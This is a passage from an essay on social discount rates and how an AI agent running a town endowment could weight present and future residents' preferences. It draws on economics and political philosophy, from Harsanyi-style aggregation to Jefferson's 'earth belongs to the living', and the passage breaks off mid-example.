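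This broader condition is called existence independence. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, combine it with the stronger Pareto principle and three other conditions: it makes no difference who has which utility, small changes in utility never cause jumps in the ranking, and adding a person is neither good nor bad in at least one case. Only critical-level rules satisfy all five. The critical level has to be constant because adding a person leaves everyone else unaffected, so their utilities can't change the level at which the addition is neither good nor bad.

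Blackorby and colleagues defend the broader condition, which covers more than the dead, with the case of colonists who settle on a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth. Neither group can affect the other, and it would be odd if the colonists had to estimate Earth's population before making a decision about their own. Blackorby and colleagues concede that someone could treat the total number of people who ever live as relevant, even if those people's utilities are not. The colonists' decision would then depend on a number they have no way to obtain.

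The 1995 paper also shows that social discounting is impossible if rankings depend only on people's welfare. This gives the view a foundation other than Sidgwick's intuition, though not an entirely independent one. The frozen-embryo case shows how this premise rules out discounting, but someone who thinks birth dates matter in themselves would reject the premise.

### How much of the past drops out

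These rules take some account of the past because the formula uses lifetime utilities, which include whatever a person has already enjoyed. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with a critical level of 2 and two people whose lifetime utilities are 4 and 1. The total is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If the second person's life ended early and her lifetime utility fell to 0, the total would also fall to 0, so the rule ranks that outcome as worse. But if an agent recalculated the total each year using only the people then alive, her death would seem to remove a negative term and raise the total to 2.

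The shape of g determines whether the past of the living matters in other ways. If g is a straight line, their past utilities cancel like those of the dead. If g flattens out, an extra unit of utility adds more to the aggregate when it goes to someone who has had little so far, so the agent has to know how much each living person has already received. Whether the agent should compensate people for past inequality in this way is controversial. The past therefore drops out entirely only if the rule gives no weight to how utility is distributed.

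That indifference is bad for Ruth in the work-and-play example, where an agent with a common discount factor holds a festival every year (0.5 for Owen against 0.3 for Ruth). She gets nothing, however long this goes on, because each year's comparison ignores the previous ones. A curved g could eventually lead the agent to build, as Owen's lifetime total grew and Ruth's did not.

### Unanimity across generations

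Impartiality between dates supports a common discount factor of 1, but a designer may want the factor to reflect stakeholders' views. Jackson and Yariv's theorem seems to rule this out. Under their assumptions, unless the common factor exactly equals one stakeholder's factor, the agent will sometimes refuse a plan that everybody wants. One solution is to change who counts as "everybody".

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) also counts the preferences of people who are not yet alive. In its model, each person lives for one period, cares to some extent about what happens afterwards, and has a successor with the same tastes and way of discounting. The planner uses a constant discount factor and gives positive weight to every person in every generation. It must follow a preference only if everyone in the present and all future generations shares it.

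Owen and Ruth both wanted revision X, which gave every resident 96 more units of utility this year, 280 fewer next year and 200 more the year after, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 turned it down. Next year's residents would not enjoy the 96 units. Starting from their own year, a successor with Owen's discount factor of 0.5 values the change at −280 + (0.5 × 200) = −180, and one with Ruth's factor of 0.9 values it at −280 + (0.9 × 200) = −100. Both successors would object, so the agent can reject X without violating unanimity across generations.

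This weaker requirement still limits the choice of factor. Feng and Ke prove that if everyone has the same tastes, the common factor must be higher than the least patient person's, so above 0.5 for Owen and Ruth. If people's tastes are linearly independent, meaning that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's, it must be higher than the most patient person's. Ruth and Owen have independent tastes in the work-and-play example, so the factor there must be above 0.9.

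To prove the second result, suppose the agent gives Ruth's taste for building a weight of 0.5 this year. With a common factor of δ, building next year must have a weight of 0.5δ. This year's Ruth already supplies 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of it, because she cares about next year too. Her successor has to supply the remaining 0.5δ − 0.45, which is positive only if δ is above 0.9. At a factor of 0.95, Ruth's successor gets a weight of 0.025 and Owen's gets 0.225. Owen's successor needs nine times as much because Owen contributes so little to next year's weight.

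Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate close to zero is justifiable. Their theorem permits one, but it only sets a minimum for the discount factor. Factors of 0.91 and 0.999 both meet that minimum. After a century, a factor of 0.91 leaves a unit of utility with less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight, while a factor of 0.999 leaves it with about nine-tenths.

The minimum also depends on who lives in the town. For each taste, only the least patient person who has it counts, and the minimum is the highest factor among the people who count. If Mina, whose factor is 0.7, moved to town and shared Ruth's taste for building, the minimum would fall from 0.9 to 0.7. If her taste then changed even slightly, so that it was no longer a combination of Ruth's and Owen's, the minimum would return to 0.9. These figures are for a long but finite horizon. With an infinite horizon, the most patient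 person sets the minimum even if everybody has the same tastes.

Feng and Ke's planner raises the same double-counting problem as Ruth's ballot, because it counts both her concern for later residents and the residents themselves. Feng and Ke acknowledge that some economists think a planner should exclude such altruistic concern. But if it did, each generation in the model would care only about its own period, and unanimity would no longer limit which discount factor the planner could choose. The planner would need some other reason for its choice, such as Sidgwick's.

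### Unanimity at every discount factor

Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, weaken unanimity without adding any people. Under their consensus Pareto principle, the agent has to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone gains at every member's discount factor, not just at their own.

Suppose the agent plans to build this year and hold festivals in the next two. It could instead hold a festival this year and build in the next two. The table shows how much Owen and Ruth would each gain from the swap at each discount factor.

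| | At Owen's factor (0.5) | At Ruth's factor (0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owen's gain | +0.125 | −0.355 |
| Ruth's gain | −0.075 | +0.213 |

Owen and Ruth each gain from the swap when judged by their own discount factor, so the ordinary Pareto principle requires it. But each would lose when judged by the other's factor, so consensus Pareto allows the agent to refuse. They agree on the swap only because Owen is willing to give up two later festivals for one now, and Ruth is willing to wait.

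Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that agreements of this kind deserve much authority. They cite evidence that people's patience is related to their socioeconomic status and to choices their parents made, though they admit the causes are unclear. If Owen is impatient because he grew up poor, a plan that takes advantage of his impatience may build the effects of that poverty into public policy. This argument is strongest for people whose impatience has a cause like that. Someone who has thought carefully about his life and still wants his pleasures early could reasonably object to it.

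When people's discount factors are distinct and their tastes are linearly independent, consensus Pareto allows the agent to average their tastes but requires it to take its discount factor from one person. Hayashi and Lombardi also require that the rule ignore people's names and that small changes in their preferences never cause a jump in the result. The agent must then weight tastes equally and always choose the discount factor at the same position in the ranking, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. For Owen, Mina and Ruth, the median is 0.7, and the agent could apply it every year without the cycle that arose when the three voted on plans directly.

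No discount factor satisfies both proposals for Owen and Ruth in the work-and-play example, because Hayashi and Lombardi require exactly 0.5 or 0.9 and Feng and Ke require something above 0.9. People live forever in Hayashi and Lombardi's model and for one period each in Feng and Ke's. Feng and Ke's model is closer to the endowment's situation, since most of the endowment's stakeholders have not been born. Hayashi and Lombardi's may be a better guide for a club whose membership will not change while its plans last.

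### Counting later selves

Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, make a similar argument about a single life. Governments often take their discount rate from market interest rates, reasoning that these rates reflect people's own preferences. Caplin and Leahy reply that this practice "rests on faith, not on logic", because people's choices today are no evidence of how they will later feel about the past.

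*Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) explains the argument with two periods and a consumer, here called Owen. This year Owen multiplies next year's utility by 0.5. Next year he will multiply this year's utility by some number *p*. He won't be able to act on that weight, because this year will be over, but a planner could take it into account. If the planner gives Owen's two selves equal weight, this year's utility gets a total weight of 1 + *p* and next year's gets 0.5 + 1, so the planner's discount factor is 1.5/(1 + *p*).

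| Weight *p* that the later Owen puts on this year | Planner's discount factor |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 |

The planner uses the same factor as Owen only if *p* is 2, meaning Owen will still think this year deserved twice as much weight as the next. If Owen discounts the past as steeply as he discounts the future, the planner treats the two years equally. For any *p* below 2, the planner is more patient than Owen. Millner and Heal explain that market outcomes can still be Pareto-efficient between a person's selves, but under plausible conditions they are the most impatient of the efficient outcomes.

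The last row suggests that weighting selves equally is not enough to make the planner impartial. If the later Owen doesn't care about the past, the planner counts next year for more than this year, which is no more impartial than the reverse. It is also hard to see how anyone could measure *p*, since no choice reveals it. And people may already make some allowance for their later selves. Ray, Vellodi and Wang, in *Backward Discounting*, model a person who partly anticipates her future regret when deciding, and a planner who corrected for that regret again would count it twice. Caplin and Leahy have a good case against copying Owen's factor, but their argument does not give the planner a precise alternative.

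### Whose impatience it is

Owen could complain that all these proposals override his preferences. He wants the town's money spent soon, and the agent evaluates plans with a factor he doesn't share. Some economists, including Marglin, have held that public decisions should reflect only the preferences of people alive now.

But when Owen chooses a festival this year over a better one next year, he is making a trade within his own life, which does not imply that a stranger's festival in 2060 matters less than his own. Most of the people who gain from the endowment's savings are other people, so the agent can decline to discount their welfare at Owen's rate without overriding his plans for himself. He may also believe that later residents have a weaker claim on the money, but that is a moral opinion about what he and others owe them, and his impatience gives it no extra authority.

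This reply works for trade-offs between lives, which include most of what the endowment does over a century, but not for the three-year swap, where Owen gives up his own festivals and Ruth also wants the swap. With a common factor of 1 and equal weights, the agent scores the swap at −0.2 and refuses it. To defend the refusal, the agent would have to appeal to the interests of Owen's later self or to doubts about where his impatience came from, and both are more contestable than impartiality between people.

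The agent could try to respect both considerations. Critical-level rules add up lifetime utilities but don't specify how the years of a life combine. Owen's lifetime utility could therefore reflect his preference for having things early, while the agent still refused to discount one person's life relative to another's. The agent would then accept the swap if Ruth and Owen had both just moved to town. But it would no longer be using one discount factor for everybody, and Owen's later years would soon count for almost nothing. Hayashi and Lombardi describe an extreme case in which a patient person shares resources with someone who cares only about today. A plan that respects both preferences gives the impatient person nothing from the second day onwards. Hayashi and Lombardi doubt that a planner could stick to this plan once that day came.

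## The view that the weights agreed at the start still bind

The agent can respect Owen's and Ruth's discount factors and still carry out its plans, as long as it doesn't give them the same weights every year. On this view, it settles the weights once, when it takes up its task, and all its later decisions must follow from them. Hayashi and Lombardi doubted that a planner could stick to a plan that leaves an impatient person with nothing later, but on this view it should, because he has already had what the plan promised him.

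### How the weights change

Suppose that in year *t* the agent compares "*a*, then P" with "*a*, then Q", and let dᵢ again be how much better P is than Q for person *i* once next year arrives. In year *t*, the difference between the two plans is

Σ wᵢ(t)γᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ(t) is person *i*'s weight in that year. A year later, the agent compares P with Q directly, and the difference is

Σ wᵢ(t+1)dᵢ

Dynamic consistency requires both sums to favour the same plan, whatever P and Q are. Suppose Owen and Ruth each have a weight of 1 this year, so that the first sum is 0.5 times Owen's gain plus 0.9 times Ruth's. If P is better than Q by 3 for Owen and worse by 2 for Ruth, the first sum is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, and the agent plans on Q. If both weights are still 1 next year, the second sum is 3 − 2 = +1, and the agent switches to P. To rule out every such reversal, Owen's and Ruth's weights next year must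 be in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9.

The agent therefore has to multiply each person's weight by that person's own discount factor every year:

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)γᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)γⱼᵗ

The denominator only rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Millner and Heal (2016) prove in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that when people's discount factors differ, a weighted sum is dynamically consistent if and only if its weights follow this rule.

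They also show that the rule has a second interpretation, in which the agent uses the lifetime measure of welfare, counted from year 0, and never changes the weights. Past utilities cancel, and the remaining terms rank plans exactly as the changing weights do. On this interpretation, Owen's weight never falls, but less of Owen's lifetime total is still to come.

### Work and play with changing weights

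The table applies the rule to the work-and-play example, with both people starting at a weight of 1 and the rescaling left out. The last two columns show what a festival is worth to Owen (0.5) and what a year of building is worth to Ruth (0.3), each multiplied by that person's weight.

| Year | Owen's weight | Ruth's weight | Festival | Building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
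| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.349 | 0.0005 | 0.105 |

The agent holds a festival in year 0, as it did with fixed weights. In year 1, a plan to build from then on scores 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while a plan to hold one more festival and then build scores (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 2.70) = 2.68. The agent builds, as it had planned. The scores are the two plans' original totals, 3.20 and 3.18, minus the 0.5 for the year-0 festival.

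By year 10, Ruth's weight is about 357 times Owen's. A festival would have to be worth about 107 to Owen, rather than 0.5, for the agent to hold another one.

Alcalá (2016) derives the same rule in a different way in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*. In his model, people with different discount factors pool their capital and decide together how much to save and how to divide the rest. If they do this efficiently, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, their weights change exactly as above. Over time, the weight of everyone except the most patient person approaches zero but never reaches it.

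How hard the agent's plan is on Owen depends on when he judges it. In year 0, he values a festival every year at 1.00 and the plan at 0.50, so he gets half of his maximum. Ruth gets 2.70 out of a possible 3.00. But in year 10 Owen would enjoy a festival as much as he did at the start. His weight of 0.001 reflects how little he cared in year 0 about what would happen ten years later.

### One stored number for each stakeholder

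Pitis also proves a possibility theorem, in which the weights can change after the agent acts. If w₁′ and w₂′ are the new weights, the two equations at the end of the impossibility proof become

w₁γ₁ = w₁′γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂′γ

These no longer conflict. Dividing the second by the first gives w₂′/w₁′ = w₂γ₂/w₁γ₁, which is Millner and Heal's rule again.

Pitis's version is more general because a person's discount factor can depend on the state and on what the agent does. Suppose Owen's factor partly reflects his chance of still living in town next year, and drops from 0.5 to 0.4 in any year when the agent cuts the bus service. His weight in year 10 then depends on how often the agent has cut the service, as well as on how many years have passed.

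An agent that uses such weights needs some memory, but not a complete record of the past. Such a record would have to distinguish more than a billion possible histories after thirty years with two possible actions a year. Pitis instead adds one number per stakeholder to the state, and the agent multiplies each number by γᵢ/γ after every step. Rewards that depend on this larger state are Markovian again. If everyone's discount factor is constant, the agent only needs to know what year it is.

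The two equations determine the ratio of the new weights but not γ, the aggregate's own discount factor. Pitis mentions several ways to choose it. The agent could use the highest individual factor, which is 0.9 here. Ruth's weight would then stay at 1 and Owen's would fall by four-ninths a year. Or the agent could make the weights add up to 1 every year. The aggregate factor would then be the weighted average of the individual factors, as in Alcalá's model, and would rise every year, whereas with fixed weights it went back to 0.70 each time.

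The choice of γ doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers at any point, because a higher γ comes with proportionally lower weights. It does matter for judging whether the agent serves the town better in 2037 than it did in 2027, or if the agent mixes old weights with new ones, as it does when the influence of past preferences fades. Pitis treats the choice of γ as a normative question and leaves it open.

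### Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal argue for changing weights mainly through a story about identical twins. On their 60th birthday, Ada and Bertha learn they will inherit the fortune of a distant cousin who left no will. They are equally wealthy and neither has children, but Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives them equal shares and leaves.

Suppose each twin receives $100,000, and Ada's discount factor is 0.8 while Bertha's is 0.95. If utility is logarithmic in spending, the money earns no interest and there is no fixed end date, each twin does best to spend a constant fraction of her remaining money every year. That fraction is one minus her discount factor, or 20% for Ada and 5% for Bertha. After ten years, Ada has about $10,700 left and Bertha about $59,900.

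A time-invariant planner who returned now would divide what is left equally, taking about $24,600 from Bertha and giving it to Ada. She would ignore the fact that Ada has had a better decade than Bertha, because nothing can change the past. A dynamically consistent planner would leave the twins alone. Bertha has about 5.6 times as much as Ada, and over ten years the rule raises Bertha's weight relative to Ada's by the same factor, (0.95/0.8)¹⁰, so this planner would choose the division the twins have already reached by spending their own money.

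Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha and suggest two reasons. The twins may still get some utility from remembering what they spent, and this utility cannot be inferred from their choices about the future. Or the date of the inheritance may matter morally, so that a fair planner should consider everything each twin has had since then. A third reason is that Bertha would have less incentive to save if she expected the planner to come back.

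Some evidence suggests that real households behave in a similar way. In *Consume now or later?* (2014), Adams, Cherchye and colleagues rejected a model of household spending with fixed weights and a common discount factor. Much of the behaviour they observed was consistent with weights that change according to the rule above. Millner and Heal infer that household choices often take account of what each member has already had. The data fit that explanation but don't rule out others, such as bargaining that happens to produce the same pattern.

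The twins' case is unusually favourable to the rule. Each twin controls her own share, so Ada is poorer only because of what she chose to spend. Owen and Ruth have no separate shares, and the agent decided that Owen would get one festival. The inheritance also has an obvious starting date, and the endowment doesn't. If the agent counted from 2017 instead of 2027, with equal weights in 2017, Ruth's weight would already be 357 times Owen's in 2027, and he wouldn't get even one festival. The agent could count from the year of the founder's gift, the year it took over, or the year Owen moved to town, and dynamic consistency doesn't favour any of these dates.

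### People born at different dates

The twins are also the same age, and both are present from the beginning. To cover people whose lives only partly overlap, Millner and Heal discount each person's utility to the year they were born. They multiply the result by that person's welfare weight and add up the products for everyone, including people not yet born. They point to an earlier model by Guillermo Calvo and Maurice Obstfeld, in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes* (1988), in which people's lives are finite but uncertain in length.

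Say Tess was born in 2000, Sam will be born in 2040, and both have a discount factor of 0.97 and a welfare weight of 1. In 2040, a unit of utility for Tess counts as 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30, and a unit for Sam counts as 1. The agent uses these figures whether it is planning in 2027 or acting in 2040.

Now suppose instead that the agent discounts living people's utility back to the current year, but still discounts Sam's back to his birth. In 2027, it makes a plan that counts Tess's unit in 2040 as 0.97¹³, or about 0.67. When 2040 arrives, it counts her unit as 1, the same as Sam's. It may abandon its plan because it has restarted Tess's discounting.

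Under this approach, Tess's impatience counts within her own life but does not affect Sam's welfare weight. The agent also ignores Tess's views on how much later generations should matter. Millner and Heal concede that this is paternalistic if people take pleasure in expecting their descendants to do well.

But the agent now gives older people less weight than younger ones. With a factor of 0.97, a unit of utility for a 60-year-old counts for about a sixth as much as one for a newborn. Everybody is treated the same way at the same age, so the difference evens out over a lifetime for Sam, whose whole life falls under the rule. It doesn't even out for a resident who is already 77 when the agent starts work in 2027. Her current utility counts for about a tenth as much as a newborn's, and she never had a higher weight when she was young. The agent could make up for this by giving her a higher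 welfare weight, but the theory doesn't determine how much higher.

### When past good fortune counts

Millner and Heal's rule does not depend on what people have actually received. If a flood cancels the first festival, Owen's weight still falls from 1 to 0.5. The agent then starts building, and Owen never gets anything.

An agent that cares about inequality between lifetimes would take into account what Owen had missed. Suppose that everyone has the same discount factor δ and that at the start the agent ranks plans by

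V = −Σ aᵢ exp(−λUᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is person *i*'s discounted lifetime utility, aᵢ is that person's weight, and λ is a positive number that measures how much the agent cares about inequality. Like a critical-level rule with a curved g, this formula favours people with low totals. In year *t*, a lifetime total consists of Hᵢ, which person *i* has already had, and δᵗFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the value in year *t* of what is still to come. The exponential then splits into two factors:

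exp(−λUᵢ) = exp(−λHᵢ) × exp(−λδᵗFᵢ)

The agent cannot change the first factor, so that factor becomes part of the weight. From year *t* on, the agent can use the same formula for future utility alone, with a new weight proportional to aᵢ exp(−λHᵢ) and with λδᵗ in place of λ. A person who was fortunate before then has a lower weight from then on.

For example, suppose Owen, Mina and Ruth start with equal weights and λ is 0.5. A few years later, their discounted utilities so far are 4, 2 and 0.

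| | Utility so far | exp(−0.5 × utility so far) | Weight now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owen | 4 | 0.135 | 0.09 |
| Mina | 2 | 0.368 | 0.24 |
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

If all three now have equally good prospects, a small gain for Ruth counts about 7.4 times as much as the same gain for Owen. If their discount factors differ, the calculation uses each person's own factor, and each λ shrinks at a different rate.

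The exponential form has an advantage over many other ways of caring about inequality, because the agent can keep using it. Dynamic consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent could count utility in 2027 double and treat all later years alike, then treat every year alike from 2028 on. It would never abandon a plan, but 2027 would have a special status for no reason. A condition called recurrence under consistent updating is meant to exclude such cases. It requires each later ranking to have the same structure as the first, although the weights can change. Weighted sums and exponential rules both meet this condition.

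Even so, a consistent agent cannot treat people equally over their whole lives and also treat them equally from each new date onwards. At the start, the agent can ignore people's names, so swapping Owen's prospects with Ruth's makes no difference. Later, their pasts differ, so the agent must consider who gets which prospects.

Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper shows why someone might want both. Suppose each has two units of grain in summer. The ant eats one and stores the other, while the grasshopper eats both. When the grasshopper begs for food in winter, Aesop's ant refuses, but in Disney's version the ants take the grasshopper in. If they split the remaining unit equally, the grasshopper ends up with 2.5 units and the ant with 1.5. A consistent planner who approves of the split in winter must also have approved of these totals in summer, when they would have seemed unfair to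 the ant.

If utility is simply the amount of grain eaten, and both animals start with equal weights, the exponential rule gives the whole unit to the ant for any positive λ, so that each has had two. But starving is much worse than missing a meal. Once utility reflects this, a grasshopper left to starve may have the lower lifetime total despite its pleasant summer, in which case the same rule favours sharing. This seems a better reason for whatever the planner does in winter than the bare fact that it agreed to a plan in summer. (Mark Machina's story of a mother who refuses to toss a coin twice raises a similar issue about chances that people have already had.)

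### When forecasts come true

History can also affect the weights through people's beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them but disagree about what it will observe. Critch proves that an efficient machine must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has since observed.

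In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement beforehand. A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With weights of 0.5 each, for instance, it always splits the cake, because splitting scores 10 + 10 = 20 and giving either person the whole cake scores 15. Under Critch's rule, if the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 27 and splitting it scores 20.

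Critch compares the machine to a device for settling bets. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) present a version of the theorem in which Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case where everyone has the same beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the result further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, and also built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behavior in a simple environment.

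Critch's theorem allows any utility function over whole histories, including a discounted sum, so the adjustment for beliefs can be combined with the one for impatience. Suppose Ruth thinks the river has a 60% chance of flooding each year, and Owen thinks it has a 10% chance. After a dry year, the agent multiplies each person's weight by their discount factor and the probability they gave to a dry year, which is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for Ruth and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Owen. Owen's weight relative to Ruth's rises by a quarter, and the agent keeps holding festivals as long as the river doesn't flood. If it floods after three dry years, Ruth's relative weight rises by a factor of 10.8 and the agent starts building. The agent makes this switch even if the river affects neither the festival nor the building.

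Both would accept this arrangement at the start, but only because each expects to win. Once the river has flooded, it is hard to see why Owen's poor forecast should make his enjoyment matter less. Pitis's proposal to use one set of probabilities for everyone avoids the problem, though it means refusing a bet that both want. Critch and Russell assume the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Without that assumption, someone might lose influence merely because the other had information they lacked. Critch and Russell add that such a contract could make negotiations more successful only if both sides are still willing to honour it after the bets are settled.

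These conditions are reasonable for two companies negotiating over a shared system, but they fit the endowment badly. Residents who don't exist yet cannot make forecasts or accept bets. The founder could have done both, but she can no longer revise her forecasts, so she would now be losing influence to living residents whose forecasts are more recent.

### Who sets the first weights

If the weights in 2027 determine all later weights, whoever chooses them also decides what the agent will do in 2060. This objection is known as first-period dictatorship, and John Ferejohn and Talbot Page first formalized it in 1978. According to Pitis, their result is that stationarity and some mild conditions imply that first-period preferences are decisive forever.

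The rule for changing weights violates stationarity, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the objection doesn't depend on the theorem. Pitis notes that first-period dictatorship is, in a sense, what dynamic consistency means. An agent that never abandons its original plan always acts on its original ranking.

One reply is that the first ranking could belong to an impartial third party who gives weight to every generation, as Feng and Ke's planner does, rather than to the people alive in 2027. The agent would still follow its first ranking forever, but that ranking would already take account of the residents of 2060. Similarly, parents who sign a will dividing their estate equally among their children, including any born later, are not favouring the children already alive.

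Pitis finds a technical problem with this reply. If there are infinitely many generations, each with a positive weight and with utilities within fixed bounds, the weights have to add up to a finite total. So the generations up to some date will together outweigh all later ones. For example, if each generation's weight is 99% of the previous one's, the first 69 generations have just over half of the total. This matters in principle to someone who thinks all generations should count equally, but 69 generations is well over a thousand years. For a fund with a finite horizon, the third party can avoid the problem by giving every generation the same weight.

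It is harder to say what the agent should do when later residents disagree with the ranking. Some disagreements are easy to accommodate. The first ranking can direct the agent to give a certain weight to whatever residents want in 2060. If they prefer a swimming pool to a library, the agent can build the pool and still be following the ranking. But if they conclude that the weights are unfair, perhaps because the agent is still holding Owen's youthful impatience against him when he is old, the agent can change the weights only if the first ranking allows it. If the ranking allows later residents to change them however they like, the original weights no longer bind anyone.

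In practice, the third party would also have an interest in the ranking, because the only people available to write it in 2027 are those alive at the time. They could choose a starting date that suits them, or give their own generation a higher welfare weight. Ada and Bertha could at least have objected to their shares on the day they received them, but Sam cannot object when the weights are set, because Sam will be born thirteen years later.

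## The view that the living decide afresh, and proposals to let past wishes fade

Sam cannot object when other people set the weights in 2027, but the agent could let him have a say later. On the view that the living decide afresh, each time the agent makes a decision it gives equal weight to everyone alive at that time, whatever it planned before. Owen's enjoyment counts as much in 2037 as it did in 2027, and the ranking that residents chose in 2027 does not bind the residents of 2060.

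### The earth belongs to the living

The best-known case for this view is in the letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). Jefferson takes it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use a property and take what it produces, without using up the property. He argues that when a landowner dies, his land returns to society, and his heir receives it only under society's laws. The owner therefore has no natural right to burden the land with debts that outlive him. If he had one, he could spend the land's income for several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole society, because its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

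To work out how long a generation can bind itself, he imagines one whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they can take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people are born and die every day, so he lets an obligation last until most of the adults who were alive when it began have died. Using French mortality tables, he calculates that this takes 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years. Debts, laws and constitutions lapse at that point, and so do perpetual gifts of land to hospitals and colleges, which are much like the founder's gift to the town.

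Jefferson argues that the power to repeal laws is not enough to make later generations free, because repeal is much harder than letting a law expire. Representation is unequal, factions capture councils and bribery corrupts them. The endowment has the same problem if the old weights stay in force until residents agree to change them, because anyone who benefits from those weights can keep them by blocking an agreement.

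Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that nature gives the living a claim only to the earth in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and he argues that people who benefit from these have an obligation they can meet only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Some debts, such as one taken on to repel an invasion, also benefit later generations. Madison's condition is that the living should not owe more than the dead advanced to them.

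The founder left the town money, not a debt, so her gift is more like Madison's improvements than Jefferson's examples. But this supports the founder's case more than that of the residents of 2027. If those residents only decide how to weight one another's interests when spending her money, they pass nothing on to the residents of 2060 except what they save.

Madison also argues that people tacitly accept established laws if they don't object to them. Without tacit assent, he says, even majority rule would not bind people as they came of age, because the rule itself needs everyone's agreement. Resetting the weights has the same problem, because a rule that gives residents equal weights every year is also something other people set up before Sam was born.

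Even if Jefferson is right, his principle doesn't support a reset every year. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he repeated that a generation may bind itself as long as most of its members are alive. Most of the town's current residents will still live there next year, so they can commit now to building then. And because they have only a usufruct, they may not use up the endowment. An agent that gives the living fresh weights every year, and considers nobody else, ignores both limits.

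### Legitimacy and locked-in values

Modern political philosophy offers other reasons for letting the living decide. According to Barrett and Schmidt, common theories hold that a legitimate state must, depending on the theory, have the consent of the people it rules, be able to justify its laws to all reasonable people among them, or act on the results of a fair democratic procedure. If similar standards apply to the agent, the weights of 2027 will have a weak claim to legitimacy by 2100, when hardly anyone who consented to them or voted on them will be alive.

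Barrett and Schmidt also discuss value lock-in, in which a society fixes its values for a very long time and later turns out to have chosen badly. In one version, a very powerful AI keeps whatever goals it had at the start. Since we may be wrong about which values are correct, they think we should be cautious about fixing them. This argument works even if the people of 2027 were entitled to choose the weights.

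On the other side, Barrett and Schmidt cite the political theorist Ludvig Beckman, who denies that today's governments rule later generations, since those generations can change or abolish the laws they inherit. If so, nobody needs to free Sam from the weights of 2027, because he can help to change them. But this argument works only if he has that power. An agent designed to keep its original weights would refuse to change them, and Beckman's argument would then be a reason not to design it that way.

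The democratic arguments can also neglect future people. Barrett and Schmidt note that the economist Kenneth Arrow appealed to democracy to defend a positive discount rate, because people's preferences usually reflect one. But the discount rate also affects people whose preferences Arrow would not consult. If the residents of 2027 follow their own preferences and spend the endowment, the residents of 2060 will have none of it left to use, even if they are free to ignore their ancestors' instructions.

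### An oil field

Millner and Heal describe a case where they think a reset is likely. A nation discovers enough oil to pay for public goods for many generations. Some citizens, the Avaricious, favour a high discount rate between generations, and others, the Benevolent, favour a low one. In each period, the citizens then alive decide how much oil to extract. Millner and Heal expect each generation to trade off its members' different opinions from its own point in time. As long as the mix of opinions stays stable, the weights on them will be the same in every period.

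Ada and Bertha, the twins who shared an inheritance, both lived through the whole decade, so Bertha could complain if the planner returned to take her savings. In the oil case, earlier and later generations have no say when the living decide.

Millner and Heal offer this as a description of what groups tend to do, and say explicitly that it does not show what they should do. To decide what groups should do, they would use their sum of lifetime utilities for people born at different dates, which ignores the citizens' opinions about later generations. The absence of later generations explains why the living may neglect them, but does not justify it. The description still matters to anyone designing the endowment's agent, because if residents can give it new instructions every year, they will probably reset the weights, whatever the agent had planned.

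Suppose each period is a decade, half the citizens have a discount factor of 0.5 per decade and half have 0.9, and utility is logarithmic in the amount extracted. With equal weights, utility in successive decades counts for 1, 0.70, 0.53 and so on, as it did for Owen and Ruth. These numbers add up to 6. The first generation's best plan is to divide the oil in the same proportions, so it extracts a sixth of the field. The second generation applies the same numbers starting from its own decade, so it extracts a sixth of what is left.

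| | First generation's plan | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extracted in decade 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Extracted in decade 2 | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Extracted in decade 3 | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Left after a century | 29% | 16% |

### How everyone can lose

Overturning the plan shifts oil from later generations to earlier ones, yet every generation loses as a group. If each extracted about 11.5% of what remained, instead of 16.7%, all of them would rate the result higher by the average they use to make their own decisions. Each would give up some oil but gain from its successors' restraint, and later generations would also inherit more. Not every citizen loses, because the Avaricious members of the first six generations would still prefer the higher rate.

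Resetting can also leave every individual worse off. Suppose the endowment's agent can pay an architect this year to draw up plans for a library wing, which would lower Owen's and Ruth's utility by 0.3 units each. Building the wing next year would lower it by 10 units each, and the year after that each would gain 14. The table gives the wing's value, excluding the architect's fee.

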